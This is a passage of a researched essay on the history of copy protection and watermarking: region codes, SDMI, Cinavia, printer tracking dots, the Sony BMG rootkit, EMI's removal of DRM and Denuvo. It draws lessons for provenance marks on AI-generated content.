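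By then the codes were much less useful to the companies that had wanted them. Studios and game publishers had begun to release their biggest titles at nearly the same time worldwide, so there was less of a gap between regional release dates to protect. They were also moving their sales online, where a shop can set its prices and catalogue by the customer's account or location without involving the device.

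This newer form of regional restriction, called geoblocking, became controversial in Australia for the same reasons as region codes. In 2016 a draft report from the government's Productivity Commission cited 2012 figures showing that Australians paid on average 50% more than Americans for digital goods. That figure covers digital goods in general, so it does not measure how much region codes added to the price of a DVD. *Don't Block Geoblocking* (2016), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, defended regional pricing against the report's criticism.

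Regional limits have returned to game consoles. In 2025 Nintendo began selling a cheaper version of the Switch 2 in Japan that works only in Japanese and only with accounts registered there. This restriction is easier to enforce than a setting in a DVD player because it depends on Nintendo's account servers as well as the console.

### The darknet argument

Four Microsoft engineers offered a general explanation in 2002 of why systems like CSS fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital works without permission, from internet file sharing to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

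1. Some users will be able to obtain any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link them to one another.

The first assumption allows for very good protection. A film might sell a million copies, with only one buyer in 100,000 able and willing to make an unprotected copy. If *p* is that chance and *N* is the number of buyers, the probability that at least one unprotected copy appears is

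1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which here is more than 99.99%. If better protection reduced the chance to one in a million, the probability would still be about 63%. The other two assumptions do the rest. Once one unprotected copy exists, people can copy it for one another and never have to deal with the protection themselves.

Biddle and colleagues also distinguished between systems where breaking one player opens all of them and systems where it reveals nothing useful about the others. CSS was their prime example of the first kind. But they thought that for works anyone can copy freely once unlocked, the strength of the protection could matter less than how well the sharing network was connected. They reasoned that even weak protection would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, and that the strongest would be useless if everyone could get every file instantly.

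Biddle and colleagues thought sharing networks were vulnerable. Lawsuits had shut down central servers and Napster, the first popular music-sharing service. Its successors had no central index, but a small fraction of their users supplied most of the files, and investigators could identify those users. Companies could also police their own networks. Biddle and colleagues still expected sharing to survive, if only among friends. They were especially dismissive of proposals to make every player check for a watermark and apply its restrictions, which they called "doomed to failure".

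They advised sellers to compete with free copies on convenience and low cost. They argued that buyers value a locked song less than the same song without a lock, so more security could reduce sales.

Streaming confirmed part of this forecast. Unauthorised copies of popular films and series still appear soon after release, as the first assumption predicts. But many people paid a monthly fee for Netflix and Spotify, which offered large catalogues and were easier to use than file-sharing programs. Biddle and colleagues had already noticed something similar in film rental, where few people would struggle with a slow download to save a few dollars.

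Their prediction about the locks was less accurate. The big video services still encrypt their films, and most subscribers don't seem to mind. They pay for a month's access and don't expect to own a copy, and the encryption rarely gets in their way. A streaming service can update its app, change its keys or refuse an insecure device at any time, because every viewer has to connect to its servers. DVD licensors couldn't do any of this after a sale.

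The argument also applies to provenance marks, but its first assumption is easier to satisfy, since people can already download unmarked models without breaking any protection. Its second assumption is weaker. An unlocked film saves the viewer money, but an unmarked picture is no more useful than a marked one to someone who doesn't mind saying that AI made it. Most people may therefore never look for an unmarked model, but those who want to pass off AI output as something else will.

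### Who still needed the licensor

The CSS licence still bound manufacturers long after the encryption had been broken. Kaleidescape sold an expensive home system that stored permanent copies of its customers' DVDs and played them without the disc. The DVD CCA sued it for breach of the licence, and an injunction took effect on 30 November 2014, fifteen years after DeCSS appeared. By then anyone with a computer and free software could do much the same. The DVD CCA could enforce the licence against Kaleidescape because the company had signed it and had a business that a court could stop.

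Enforcement lasted where people continued to need something from the party that set the rules. Manufacturers needed a licence to sell players openly, WinDVD's customers needed new keys to watch new films, and streaming subscribers need the server whenever they watch. The owner of an altered DVD player needed only discs from the studios, which any shop would sell. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its developer.

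## Watermarks in music, film and printed pages

Film studios encrypted their DVDs from the start, but record companies had been selling music on unencrypted CDs since the early 1980s. By the late 1990s anyone with a computer could turn a CD into MP3 files small enough to send over the internet. Record companies hoped to control those copies with a watermark that stays in the music when someone copies it, and with players that would detect the watermark and apply its restrictions. Film studios, e-book sellers and printer manufacturers also used hidden marks as evidence, to trace a copy or a printed page after it had turned up.

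### The Secure Digital Music Initiative

Record companies, electronics manufacturers and technology firms formed the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) in late 1998, and it published its first specification for portable players in July 1999. *SDMI*, an overview from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reports more than 150 member organisations and describes a plan in two phases. In the first phase, players would accept any music, protected or not, but would contain a detector for a watermark from Aris Technologies, which soon became part of Verance. When record companies began to release protected music, the watermark would signal that the player needed an upgrade. Owners who declined it could still play their old files but not the new releases.

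In the second phase, upgraded players would also read copying instructions hidden in the music. TWICE, a trade magazine for electronics retailers, reported that the instructions could forbid copying or allow one or more copies. The instructions would have applied to CDs as well as downloads.

The plan depended on manufacturers agreeing to build players that enforced the watermark. SDMI's specification was voluntary, and MP3 players, unlike DVD players, worked without keys from a licensor. Customers had no reason to prefer a player that might block some songs. Record companies could have changed this only by releasing music that ordinary players could not play, and they would then have lost sales to everyone who owned one.

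### The public challenge

SDMI still had to choose the technology for the second phase. In September 2000 it invited the public to test six candidates, four of them watermarks. Participants could download samples of marked music and had three weeks to make the marks undetectable without noticeably harming the sound. SDMI kept the detectors on its own servers and published no documentation. According to eWeek's *Sound Hack?* (2001), participants waited six to eight hours for each result, and anyone who wanted the $10,000 prize had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

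Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox that gave up the prize so that it could publish. In October the team announced that it had defeated all four watermarks and that SDMI's own server had confirmed the results (*Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list by Horns, 2000). By SDMI's official count, one of the six technologies had failed within three weeks. eWeek noted that Felten's team and other groups reporting success had not followed the official rules, and SDMI disputed whether the altered music had kept its quality.

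*Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001), the team's full paper, reported on the inner workings of the technologies. The team had studied them without documentation or direct access to any of the software. In the questions and answers that accompanied the October statement, the team argued that the test had been unrealistically hard, because once players went on sale, every owner would have a working detector at home and would know more than the participants had.

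The team did not think better watermarks would make SDMI's plan work. SDMI wanted each device to enforce rules against its own owner, who could take it apart, and every device would have to contain the information needed to find the mark. The team still answered "No!" to the question of whether watermarking was infeasible as a technology, and instead blamed how SDMI meant to use it.

### The threat to the researchers

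A workshop on information hiding accepted the team's paper for April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a senior vice president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure that the workshop's copies were destroyed (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*). He argued that the contest terms did not permit publication, so publishing could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American anti-circumvention law. One of the four watermarks, Verance's, was already in use on DVD-Audio discs, and Oppenheim said that disclosure would endanger it. He sent copies of the letter to Princeton and to the US Navy laboratory connected with the workshop.

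On 26 April, Felten (2001) read the workshop a short statement instead of the paper. He said the threats had extended to the organisers and to everyone's employers, and that litigation was "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain" whatever the merits of the case.

The researchers sued in June, asking a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The RIAA denied that it would ever have sued them and promised not to sue over a presentation at the USENIX security conference, where the team published the paper in August. The judge dismissed the case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team would have preferred a ruling it could enforce, but decided not to appeal because the government and the industry had both said that the law did not threaten such research.

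The letter delayed one paper by about four months, but it did not keep the weaknesses secret, because a French group had published its own results by January. The letter also discouraged other researchers. In a declaration listed by EFF, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told the court that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system for protecting video sent to a screen. He said he would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit. The companies relying on HDCP therefore lost the benefit of his work, and attackers who found the same flaws had no reason to report them.

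### Why SDMI stopped

SDMI's members met in Amsterdam in May 2001 but could not agree on any combination of technologies under rules that required what a spokesman called "pretty close to unanimity". They planned to discuss the project's future in September but cancelled the meeting. TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future* quotes a spokeswoman as saying it would be "premature to meet with the marketplace in flux". The second phase never began, so there was no upgrade for the first-phase watermark to signal.

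The challenge probably contributed to this failure, but the evidence suggests it was not the only cause. SDMI's May statement, quoted by The Register, listed "survivability to attack" as one of several criteria, including audio quality and efficiency. Leonardo Chiariglione, who had directed the project, later said that the most sensitive listeners could hear every candidate watermark. One member told TWICE that support had faded because record companies were already adopting other firms' DRM for their download services. A watermark that several industries must adopt together can fail because they disagree, before anyone breaks it in products on sale.

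### Cinavia

Verance tried again with films. Its audio watermark, Cinavia, became part of the licence for AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs. Copyright and Technology's *AACS Publishes Final Adopter Agreement* (2009) called this a "lifeline" for Verance, whose earlier watermark had reached few homes outside the unsuccessful DVD-Audio format. Manufacturers could not easily refuse the new terms, which required a Cinavia detector in Blu-ray players, because they needed the AACS keys to make the players at all. *Cinavia DRM* (Ganesh, 2012) reported that the rule covered players submitted for licensing after 1 February 2012. Older models could stay on sale without the detector.

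A studio adds the watermark to a film's soundtrack, where it survives compression and even re-recording through a microphone. One version is for cinema soundtracks, which home players should never encounter, so a player that detects it stops the film. Another version is for films sold on disc. A player that detects this one checks for the AACS encryption found on genuine discs and mutes the sound if the encryption is missing.

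The detector worked on all three copies that Ganesh tried on a PlayStation 3, even a noisy recording made in a cinema. The console stopped playing that recording within seconds. It muted one disc copy in under a minute and another after more than twenty minutes.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of Cinavia's effect on piracy. Ganesh, a technology journalist, argued that it would be small. By 2012 most unauthorised films circulated as files, which people watched on computers and cheap media players that had no AACS licence and so no detector. He thought the watermark would work mainly against counterfeit discs, and the person whose film went silent might have bought the disc in good faith. This is one writer's reasoning, but it follows from the licence, which could bind only the companies that signed it. In August 2013, eighteen months after the rule took effect, a maker of disc-copying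 software announced a product that removed the watermark.

The effect on legitimate owners is clearer. Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017) assures customers that original discs play normally. But a licensed player could mute copies that people had made of their own discs on a hard drive. Ganesh gave speed as a reason for making such copies. One of his discs took more than two minutes to reach the start of the film, while a copy took about five seconds. He acknowledged that American law forbade bypassing the encryption to make the copy, so these owners had a weaker legal position than the Australians who played imported discs.

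According to Ganesh, studios paid Verance four cents per disc and $50 per marked soundtrack, so a studio releasing a million copies of a film would pay Verance about $40,000. Player manufacturers paid between $10,000 and $300,000 a year, depending on how many players they sold. He expected the companies to pass these costs on to customers.

Even so, AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) still has a special category for large studios that have licensed the watermark from Verance, and refers to claims they may bring as beneficiaries of the agreement. It lists Disney, Sony and a Warner Bros. company among AACS LA's founders, so studios that benefited from the watermark had helped to create the licensing body.

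### Felten's ranking of watermark designs

In 2006 Randy Picker, a law professor, suggested hiding buyers' financial details in media files so that they would hesitate to share them. Felten responded with a general account of when watermarks fail, Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail*, on the blog he ran at Princeton. He ranked four designs from strongest to weakest:

1. Every copy of a work carries the same mark. The public doesn't know where the mark is and has no device that can detect it.
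2. Every copy carries the same mark, but consumer devices check for it.
3. Each consumer's copy carries its own mark.
4. Each consumer's copy carries its own mark, and everyone knows how to read it.

The ranking follows from how much the public can learn about the mark. Someone with one marked song and no detector cannot tell which parts of the sound carry the mark, or whether a change to the file has affected it. A detector in a consumer device has to contain the mark's location, and its owner can use it to check whether the mark is still there. Individually marked copies reveal information even without a detector, because they differ only in their marks. Publishing how to read the marks reveals whatever was still secret.

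Felten observed that copy protection always uses one of the weaker kinds of watermark, because either every player has to check for the mark or every buyer has to receive a different one. SDMI and Cinavia both rely on players to check for the mark. The strongest kind puts the same mark in every copy and keeps the detector secret. It cannot restrict copying, but a record company could use it to search radio broadcasts or websites for its songs.

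An AI developer that keeps its detector private is closer to the first class, but a private detector is little use to a reader who wants to check a photograph. The European Code of Practice allows several forms of detection, including an online service. This discloses less than downloadable software because the developer can keep the key and limit the number of queries. Developers of text watermark detectors face the same choice.

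Felten ranked the designs by how well they withstand deliberate attacks, but the ranking does not predict how many people will attack them. Several marks from the lower-ranked classes have identified people for years, mainly because most of those people did not tamper with the marks.

### Awards screeners

Studios send copies of their films, called screeners, to people who vote for the Academy Awards. Many of the films are still in cinemas, so a leaked screener can do commercial damage. In late 2003, after briefly trying to stop sending screeners, the major studios sent voters individually marked videocassettes. Voters first had to agree in writing not to share them.

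A forensic mark for this purpose needs to carry only a little information. A mark made of *b* yes-or-no elements can distinguish 2^*b* copies, so 13 elements are enough for 8,192 recipients, and the Academy had fewer voters than that. A two-hour film has room to repeat such a mark many times. Studios already marked cinema prints in a similar way, with a different pattern of dots in a few frames of each print, so that they could trace a bootleg to the cinemas that had shown that print.

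In January 2004, copies of that season's screeners, including *Something's Gotta Give*, appeared online. The watermark led investigators to an actor who belonged to the Academy. He told them he had been sending his screeners to an acquaintance in Illinois, whom the FBI then arrested. The Academy expelled the actor in February, and later that year a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000.

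The mark did not stop the leak, and screeners have continued to appear online since. It identified only the cassette, and investigators needed the studio's mailing list, the signed agreement and the actor's own account to establish who was responsible for the leak. In a less conclusive case in December 2015, investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a disc sent to a film executive, who said he had never seen it. A mark can therefore identify whose copy was leaked without identifying the person who leaked it.

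Investigators can tolerate this uncertainty because they can look for other evidence before accusing anyone. A Blu-ray player that detects Cinavia must act immediately, before anyone can consider an innocent explanation.

### E-books with buyer marks

Some publishers have replaced DRM with watermarks that identify the buyer. When Pottermore, J. K. Rowling's online shop, began selling the Harry Potter e-books in March 2012, the files from its own site had no DRM, but each carried a watermark linked to the purchase. In 2015 several of Germany's largest publishing groups also replaced DRM with buyer watermarks.

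A marked e-book opens in anything that reads the format, while a locked one opens only in approved software and can become unreadable when the buyer changes device or the shop closes. The buyer of a marked e-book can move it to a new phone or lend it to a spouse without noticing the mark. Unlike the film studios, e-book sellers usually tell customers about the marks, hoping to discourage them from posting the files publicly.

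These marks belong to Felten's third class, so a determined buyer would have a fair chance of defeating them. Publishers accepted that risk to spare ordinary readers the trouble of DRM. How much the marks deter sharing is uncertain, because a publisher can count the marked copies it finds online but not the copies people decided not to post.

Buyers' feelings about a mark also depend on what it contains. A stranger who finds a file marked only with a transaction number learns nothing about the buyer from it, but the shop can look the buyer up if it has grounds to. If the mark contains a name or the financial details Picker discusses, losing a phone can expose them, so even honest buyers have a reason to want the mark removed.

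### Yellow dots on printed pages

Colour printers are the longest-running example. Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reported that the dots from one Xerox line encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots are very hard to see because they are yellow on white paper and less than a millimetre across. The printer repeats the pattern across the page, so an investigator may need only a fragment of the page to read it.

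Central banks began to worry in the early 1990s that cheap colour copiers would let anyone print banknotes, and manufacturers feared heavy regulation if that happened. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a blog post based mainly on American and European government documents, reconstructs the agreement between them. The industry was then almost entirely Japanese and negotiated through one trade association, which proposed a "voluntary arrangement" that seems to have begun in 1993. Each manufacturer would add tracking dots and send the association a list of its codes every year. The association supplied software to law enforcement agencies, and by 1998 about 23 countries were receiving it on floppy disks.

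To trace a forged note, an investigator scanned it, and software identified the manufacturer of the machine that printed it. The investigator then called that company's designated contact, who identified the individual machine at no charge. Some companies were slow to cooperate, and by 1997 the central banks were keeping track of which ones.

Very few companies had to agree to print the dots. EFF later listed printers from 18 brands and recorded dots on at least one model from every brand except Oki and Samsung. Several of the brands, including Savin and Lanier, belonged to Ricoh, so there were even fewer independent manufacturers. EFF warns that a printer without visible dots may mark its pages in another way, and in 2017 it thought that all recent colour laser printers probably marked their pages in some way.

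The public learned of the system about a decade after it began. In October 2004 the press reported that Dutch authorities had used the dots to pursue counterfeiters, and an American report on the technology followed in November. EFF then asked its supporters to send in test pages. Its researchers compared the pages, worked out the Xerox code, and published a program for reading it in October 2005. By then the US Secret Service had acknowledged a deal with some manufacturers. EFF also sent freedom-of-information requests to ten federal agencies, which began to release documents about the arrangement in 2008.

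### The privacy objection to the dots

EFF's main objection was that the dots identify people who have done nothing wrong. Its lawyer Lee Tien cited the secret pamphlets of Soviet dissidents, who had depended on the anonymity of paper. The Secret Service said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting, but EFF pointed out that no law prevented other uses.

European records support this concern. Europol, the EU's police agency, began to centralise the tracing of printers in the early 2000s. The stated purpose was to investigate counterfeit currency, but by 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Some of those documents may have been forged passports or other evidence of serious crime. But the public had no chance to discuss the wider use, because officials had not told people about the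 original use.

People sometimes give the dots more credit than the evidence supports. In 2017 The Intercept published a secret document from the National Security Agency (NSA), and outside experts read the printing date from its dots. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA checked its own records and found that six people had printed the document, one of whom had emailed the news site from a work computer. Many commentators assumed instead that the FBI had found the source through the dots.

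The dots have also been used outside police work to expose forgeries. In January 2025 collectors examined Pokémon cards that a grading company had certified as prototypes from the mid-1990s. The dots on many of them encoded a 2024 printing date. The company asked owners to return the cards for investigation.

Whoever printed those cards had a strong financial reason to avoid the dots and ample opportunity to learn about them. EFF had published its decoding program nineteen years earlier, and researchers in Dresden had released software in 2018 that let people conceal which printer they had used. The cards still had the dots, probably because the forger didn't know about them or didn't think a buyer would look.

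### Why marks used as evidence lasted longer

SDMI's watermark never restricted a song, and a commercial product for removing Cinavia appeared within eighteen months of Cinavia becoming compulsory. Printer dots have provided evidence for more than thirty years, partly because they don't interfere with printing. Marked e-books also open normally, so ordinary owners of either have no reason to look for a way to remove the marks. When a watermark mutes a film, the owner learns it is there and has a reason to buy a tool that removes it.

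Secrecy also helped, though less consistently. Few people who bought a colour printer in the 1990s knew about the dots, and manufacturers did not want to tell them. But people who received screeners knew that the studios could trace the copies, and most e-book buyers know that their copies can be traced too. Most people seem to have left the mark alone simply because it did them no harm, and those who wanted to misuse a copy often forgot about the mark or underestimated it.

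Control of the detector mattered more for marks that depended on secrecy. The studios never gave voters a device for reading screener marks, so a voter who tried to remove one could not check whether it was gone. The printer manufacturers lost this advantage in 2005, at least for one line of Xerox machines. But a stranger who decodes the dots gets a serial number, and only the manufacturer or the seller may know who bought that machine. The Pokémon collectors needed only the date, which was in the public part of the code.

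The comparison makes evidential marks look somewhat more effective than they are. Studios and police publicise successful traces and rarely mention the copies on which they found no readable mark, whereas everyone notices when a lock fails. Marks also have an easier task. A mark that identifies one leak in ten can still be worth using, but a lock that lets one copy through no longer protects the work from anyone who can download that copy.

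A provenance mark on AI output can be as unobtrusive as the printer dots, but it cannot be kept secret as they were, because the laws that require it also publicise it. It is also meant to do something harder than trace an occasional leak. A newspaper that finds no mark on a photograph would like to conclude that no AI made it, but neither the screener marks nor the printer dots supported that kind of conclusion. A page without dots could still have come from a colour laser printer.

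## Copy protection on music downloads and PC games

After the Secure Digital Music Initiative collapsed, record companies tried to protect music without player manufacturers' help. They sold CDs containing software that ran on the buyer's computer, and they let download shops sell their songs only as copy-protected files. PC game publishers use similar protection today. Music and games offer better evidence than films of whether protection is worth its cost, because economists have estimated what a record label gained by removing protection and what game publishers lose when someone breaks theirs.

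### Sony BMG's protected CDs

Sony BMG, a joint venture that Sony and Bertelsmann formed in 2004, wanted to stop "casual piracy", in which people copied a CD for friends or put its songs on file-sharing networks. Its protected discs played normally on a stereo, but on a Windows computer the buyer had to accept a licence and install software from the disc before hearing any music. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), the software allowed three copies of each disc and transferred songs only to portable players that used Microsoft's secure formats or, in some cases, Sony's own. This excluded Apple's iPod, which used neither.

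Sony BMG bought its CD copy-protection software from two suppliers. XCP, from the British company First 4 Internet, appeared on 52 titles from April 2005, and customers bought about three million of those discs. MediaMax, from the American company SunnComm, had been on some Bertelsmann CDs since 2003. Customers bought about 14 million discs carrying one of its two versions.

XCP hid its files from Windows so that owners could not easily find and disable it. A virus could hide from security software in the same way. MediaMax 5.0, the newer version, installed some files before the buyer accepted the licence and left them there if the buyer refused. A flaw in those files could let someone with limited access to a shared computer take full control of it.

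Neither program appeared in the Windows list of removable software. Until December 2005, a customer who wanted to uninstall one had to fill in a form, give an email address and wait for a reply. People who deleted XCP by hand could disable their CD drive, and some antivirus programs did the same damage. The first uninstallers also created new security holes, according to Sony BMG's settlement with 39 states and the District of Columbia (State Attorneys General, *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance*, 2006). The licence also contained terms that few people would expect with a CD, such as a requirement that a buyer who went bankrupt delete any copies of the music from the computer.

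The programmer Mark Russinovich publicly described the hidden software at the end of October 2005, and in November Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and offered unprotected replacements. Shops had received about five million of the discs and sold about three million. More than a year later, about three million had still not been returned. The recall therefore seems to have recovered mainly unsold stock, while most customers kept their discs.

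Under the December 2006 settlement, Sony BMG paid the states $4.25 million and offered $25 to $175 to customers whose drives had stopped working. It also promised not to hide software on customers' computers again and to have an outside expert test any future protection before release. A separate settlement with the FTC covered repairs of up to $150 and required the company to get consent before installing anything. Sony BMG did not admit breaking the law, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007).

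The states objected to how Sony BMG had enforced its limit on copies, but took no position on whether a record company may set such a limit. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Rootkits Be Gone* (2007) argued that a ban on hidden software would make this kind of protection much easier to defeat, because anyone could find the software. By then Sony BMG had already given up protected CDs.

A government that required everyone running an open-weight model to use watermarking software would face the same conflict. To work on an unwilling operator's computer, the software would have to hide or resist removal, and the settlements barred Sony BMG from using software that did either.

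### The end of DRM in download shops

The major record labels required online shops to sell their music with DRM. A song from Apple's iTunes Store would play on any iPod in the household but was harder to move between computers, and songs from Microsoft's Zune shop did not play on other companies' devices. But shops sold most of the same albums on unprotected CDs, so DRM on downloads could do little to keep copies off the internet.

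EMI became the first major label to drop DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007. Barney Wragg, the executive responsible, told Zhang (2014) in an interview for *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* that DRM made it "cumbersome" for customers to use their music and had never protected against flagrant piracy. The other three major labels were so unhappy, he recalled, that they stopped inviting him to industry meetings. But by the end of January 2008 all three had begun selling music without DRM on Amazon, and by April 2009 they had also dropped it at Apple, which had more than 80% of online music sales.

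This came too late for people who had bought locked songs from other shops. To play such a song, a computer had to fetch a key from the shop's licence server. It stored the key, so the song kept playing on that machine, but a buyer who replaced the computer needed the server again. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of its closed MSN Music shop that it would stop issuing keys at the end of August. After complaints, it promised to keep the servers running until the end of 2011. Yahoo closed its servers in September 2008 and offered customers refunds or replacement songs. Walmart announced that it would shut down its servers that October, then reversed the decision when customers objected.

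The closures did not affect people who had copied the same songs illegally. Zhang suggests that some customers may even have turned to piracy to avoid such problems later. A provenance mark that can be read only through the developer's server would likewise become unreadable if that server shut down, so it matters that the European Code requires a company that closes down to hand over its detector.

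### What EMI gained

Because EMI dropped DRM two years before the other labels finished doing so, Zhang could compare its sales with theirs. She chose artists at random from the four major labels and collected American sales figures for 5,864 of their albums. All the albums dated from before 2007, so no label could have released them with the end of DRM in mind. A simplified version of her main equation is

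log(online sales + 1) = β × (EMI album after April 2007) + album effect + month effect + other controls

The album effect accounts for whatever stays the same about an album, such as its genre. The month effect accounts for changes that affected every label, such as the growth of online shopping. β is the growth in EMI's sales after it dropped DRM that these two effects don't explain. Zhang's preferred estimate of β is 0.099, which is a rise of about 10% (*e*^0.099 ≈ 1.10). Other versions of the calculation gave rises of between 9% and 15%. EMI's albums had not been gaining on the others before April 2007, so the rise does not look like part of an earlier trend.

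The less popular albums gained most. The later journal version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a rise of 40% for lower-selling albums and no benefit for top sellers. In the 2014 draft, the rise was 24% for albums that had sold fewer than 100,000 copies in their first three years and 30% for those below 25,000. The result for top sellers is much less certain than "no benefit" suggests, because the draft's margin of error for albums that had sold more than a million copies runs from a fall of about 32% to a rise of about 23%.

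Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music when friends share it, whereas they already know the hits from the radio. To test this, she looked at EMI artists, such as Al Green, who had also made albums for other labels. Those albums still had DRM, so they were no easier to use than before. But the less popular ones sold about 20% more after EMI removed DRM, as they would if listeners had discovered the artist through an unlocked EMI album. However, sales of the same artists' moderately successful albums on other labels fell by about 19%, which discovery does not obviously explain.

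The comparison has other limits. Some customers may have bought EMI albums instead of locked albums from its rivals, in which case the industry as a whole gained less than 10%. Apple also sold EMI's unlocked songs in better sound quality at first, which may have attracted some buyers. Zhang had no data on piracy, which may have risen along with sales. Even so, EMI had feared losing income without DRM, and it sold more music in the two years after dropping it. By Zhang's rough calculation, EMI sold about 815,000 more albums, worth a little over $8 million.

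She warns against applying the result to films, books or games, which people discover and use differently from music. PC games also differ because a publisher that protects a new game usually has no unprotected version on sale.

### Denuvo and the first twelve weeks

Many large publishers protect their PC games with Denuvo, software that makes a game's program difficult to alter and so prevents people from disabling its DRM. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) reports that publishers pay for it by subscription and often remove it a few months after release.

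How long Denuvo's protection lasts has varied widely. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that crackers, the people who break copy protection, needed about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. A later version held for about a year and a half, but in 2017 cracked copies were again appearing on release day. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two crackers were working on Denuvo, and progress was slow.

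William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, used this variation to estimate what the protection is worth. His study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, covers 86 games released on Steam, the largest PC game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release weekly sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of Steam reviews and players, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains.

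The method works only if the timing of cracks is close to random. If crackers had always attacked the most popular games first, a comparison of cracked and intact games would mix the effect of the crack with the effect of popularity. Volckmann looked for anything that predicted a fast crack, including price, genre and user ratings, and found nothing, so he could treat the timing as close to random. A game cracked in its third week should otherwise resemble one that was still intact at that point, so the difference in their later sales measures how much the crack reduced sales.

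A crack in the week of release reduced a game's total revenue by about 20%, according to WN Hub. One after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing. The loss shrinks because games sell mostly at the start. A simple model gives nearly the same figures. If sales fall by a fifth every week, and a crack takes away a fifth of all the sales that follow, then a crack after *t* weeks costs

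loss = 0.20 × 0.80^*t*

of total revenue. That is 20% at launch, 5% after six weeks and just over 1% after twelve. A game that would have earned $50 million loses $10 million if the crack appears at launch and about $2.5 million if it appears after six weeks. Protection that holds for those six weeks therefore saves the publisher about $7.5 million, minus the fee.

Reports of the study disagree about its averages. TechSpot describes 15% as the average share of total revenue that Denuvo protected, while heise online's *Games* describes the same figure as the average shortfall for cracked games over their first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. According to both, the protection matters for about three months. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove it after that at little cost, and might win over some customers who dislike DRM.

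We can't learn much from Volckmann's estimate about how many people refused to buy a game because of Denuvo. Every game in his sample used it, so those people were missing from the sales of cracked and intact games alike. Zhang measured what a seller gained by removing restrictions from its own customers, while Volckmann measured what sellers lost when an outsider broke the protection. Both effects could be present at once, with game publishers losing some sales to piracy and others to Denuvo.

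### Costs to paying players

Players have complained for years that Denuvo slows games down. McNally writes that research supports both sides, depending on who did it. *Resident Evil Village* is one of the better-documented cases. In 2021 Digital Foundry, which tests game performance, found that a cracked copy ran more smoothly than the version on sale. The publisher, Capcom, then updated its anti-piracy technology, and the stuttering largely disappeared. Capcom had combined Denuvo with its own protection, so the case does not show which one caused the stuttering.

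Other failures have stopped paying customers from playing at all. In November 2021, several Denuvo games would not start for some owners, apparently because a domain name the software needed had expired. The same month, Intel warned that about fifty games might not run properly on its new processors because the games' DRM could wrongly treat part of the chip as a second computer. Updates had fixed those games by the end of January 2022.

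These incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. Research from the Rotterdam School of Management, reported in the school's *Studie*, suggests that games with Denuvo receive worse ratings than games without it. Players may rate these games lower because of technical faults or because they object to DRM on principle.

### Games released in 2026

Denuvo was working well at the beginning of 2026. Flores (2026) reported in *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2025 Has Been Cracked* that *Doom: The Dark Ages* was the first of the previous year's Denuvo games to be cracked. Its protection had lasted more than six months, long past the period that matters most for sales.

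Several of this year's games did much worse. Capcom's *Pragmata* was cracked after about a month and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* shortly after its launch, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). By mid-September, crackers had also broken *Resident Evil Requiem* and *007 First Light*, both released in 2026. DoNews' *《影之刃零》PC版遭破解，Denuvo防护上线不足一月即失守* (2026) reports that *Phantom Blade Zero*, released on 29 October, was cracked in less than four weeks, but this is an automatically generated news brief and needs confirming. Crackers also broke six games in a single day in early September, but those included titles several years old, on which the publishers had little left to lose.

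A separate workaround has allowed some people to play new Denuvo games on release day. It requires them to weaken the security of their computers, and many are unwilling to take that risk.

Even a month of protection saves some revenue. In the simple model above, a crack after four weeks costs about 8% of revenue, compared with 20% for a crack at launch. These figures are only a rough guide for 2026, since the games Volckmann studied came out between 2014 and 2022.

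Denuvo also went to court in September, suing an unidentified person who uses the name voices38 for allegedly breaking the protection on 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Denuvo wants damages and an order covering "past, present, or future" games. Denuvo does not own the games, as McNally points out, so it relies on anti-circumvention law instead of ordinary copyright. The defendant replied online that "everything will continue as normal".

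The lawsuit did have some effect on others. Two weeks later, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that a group called DenuvOwO had announced it was stopping. But according to *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026), Denuvo's requests for information had failed to identify the defendant by 28 November. Denuvo planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next. By the time a court decides the case, most of the games on the list will be long past their twelfth week.

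### How long a provenance mark has to last

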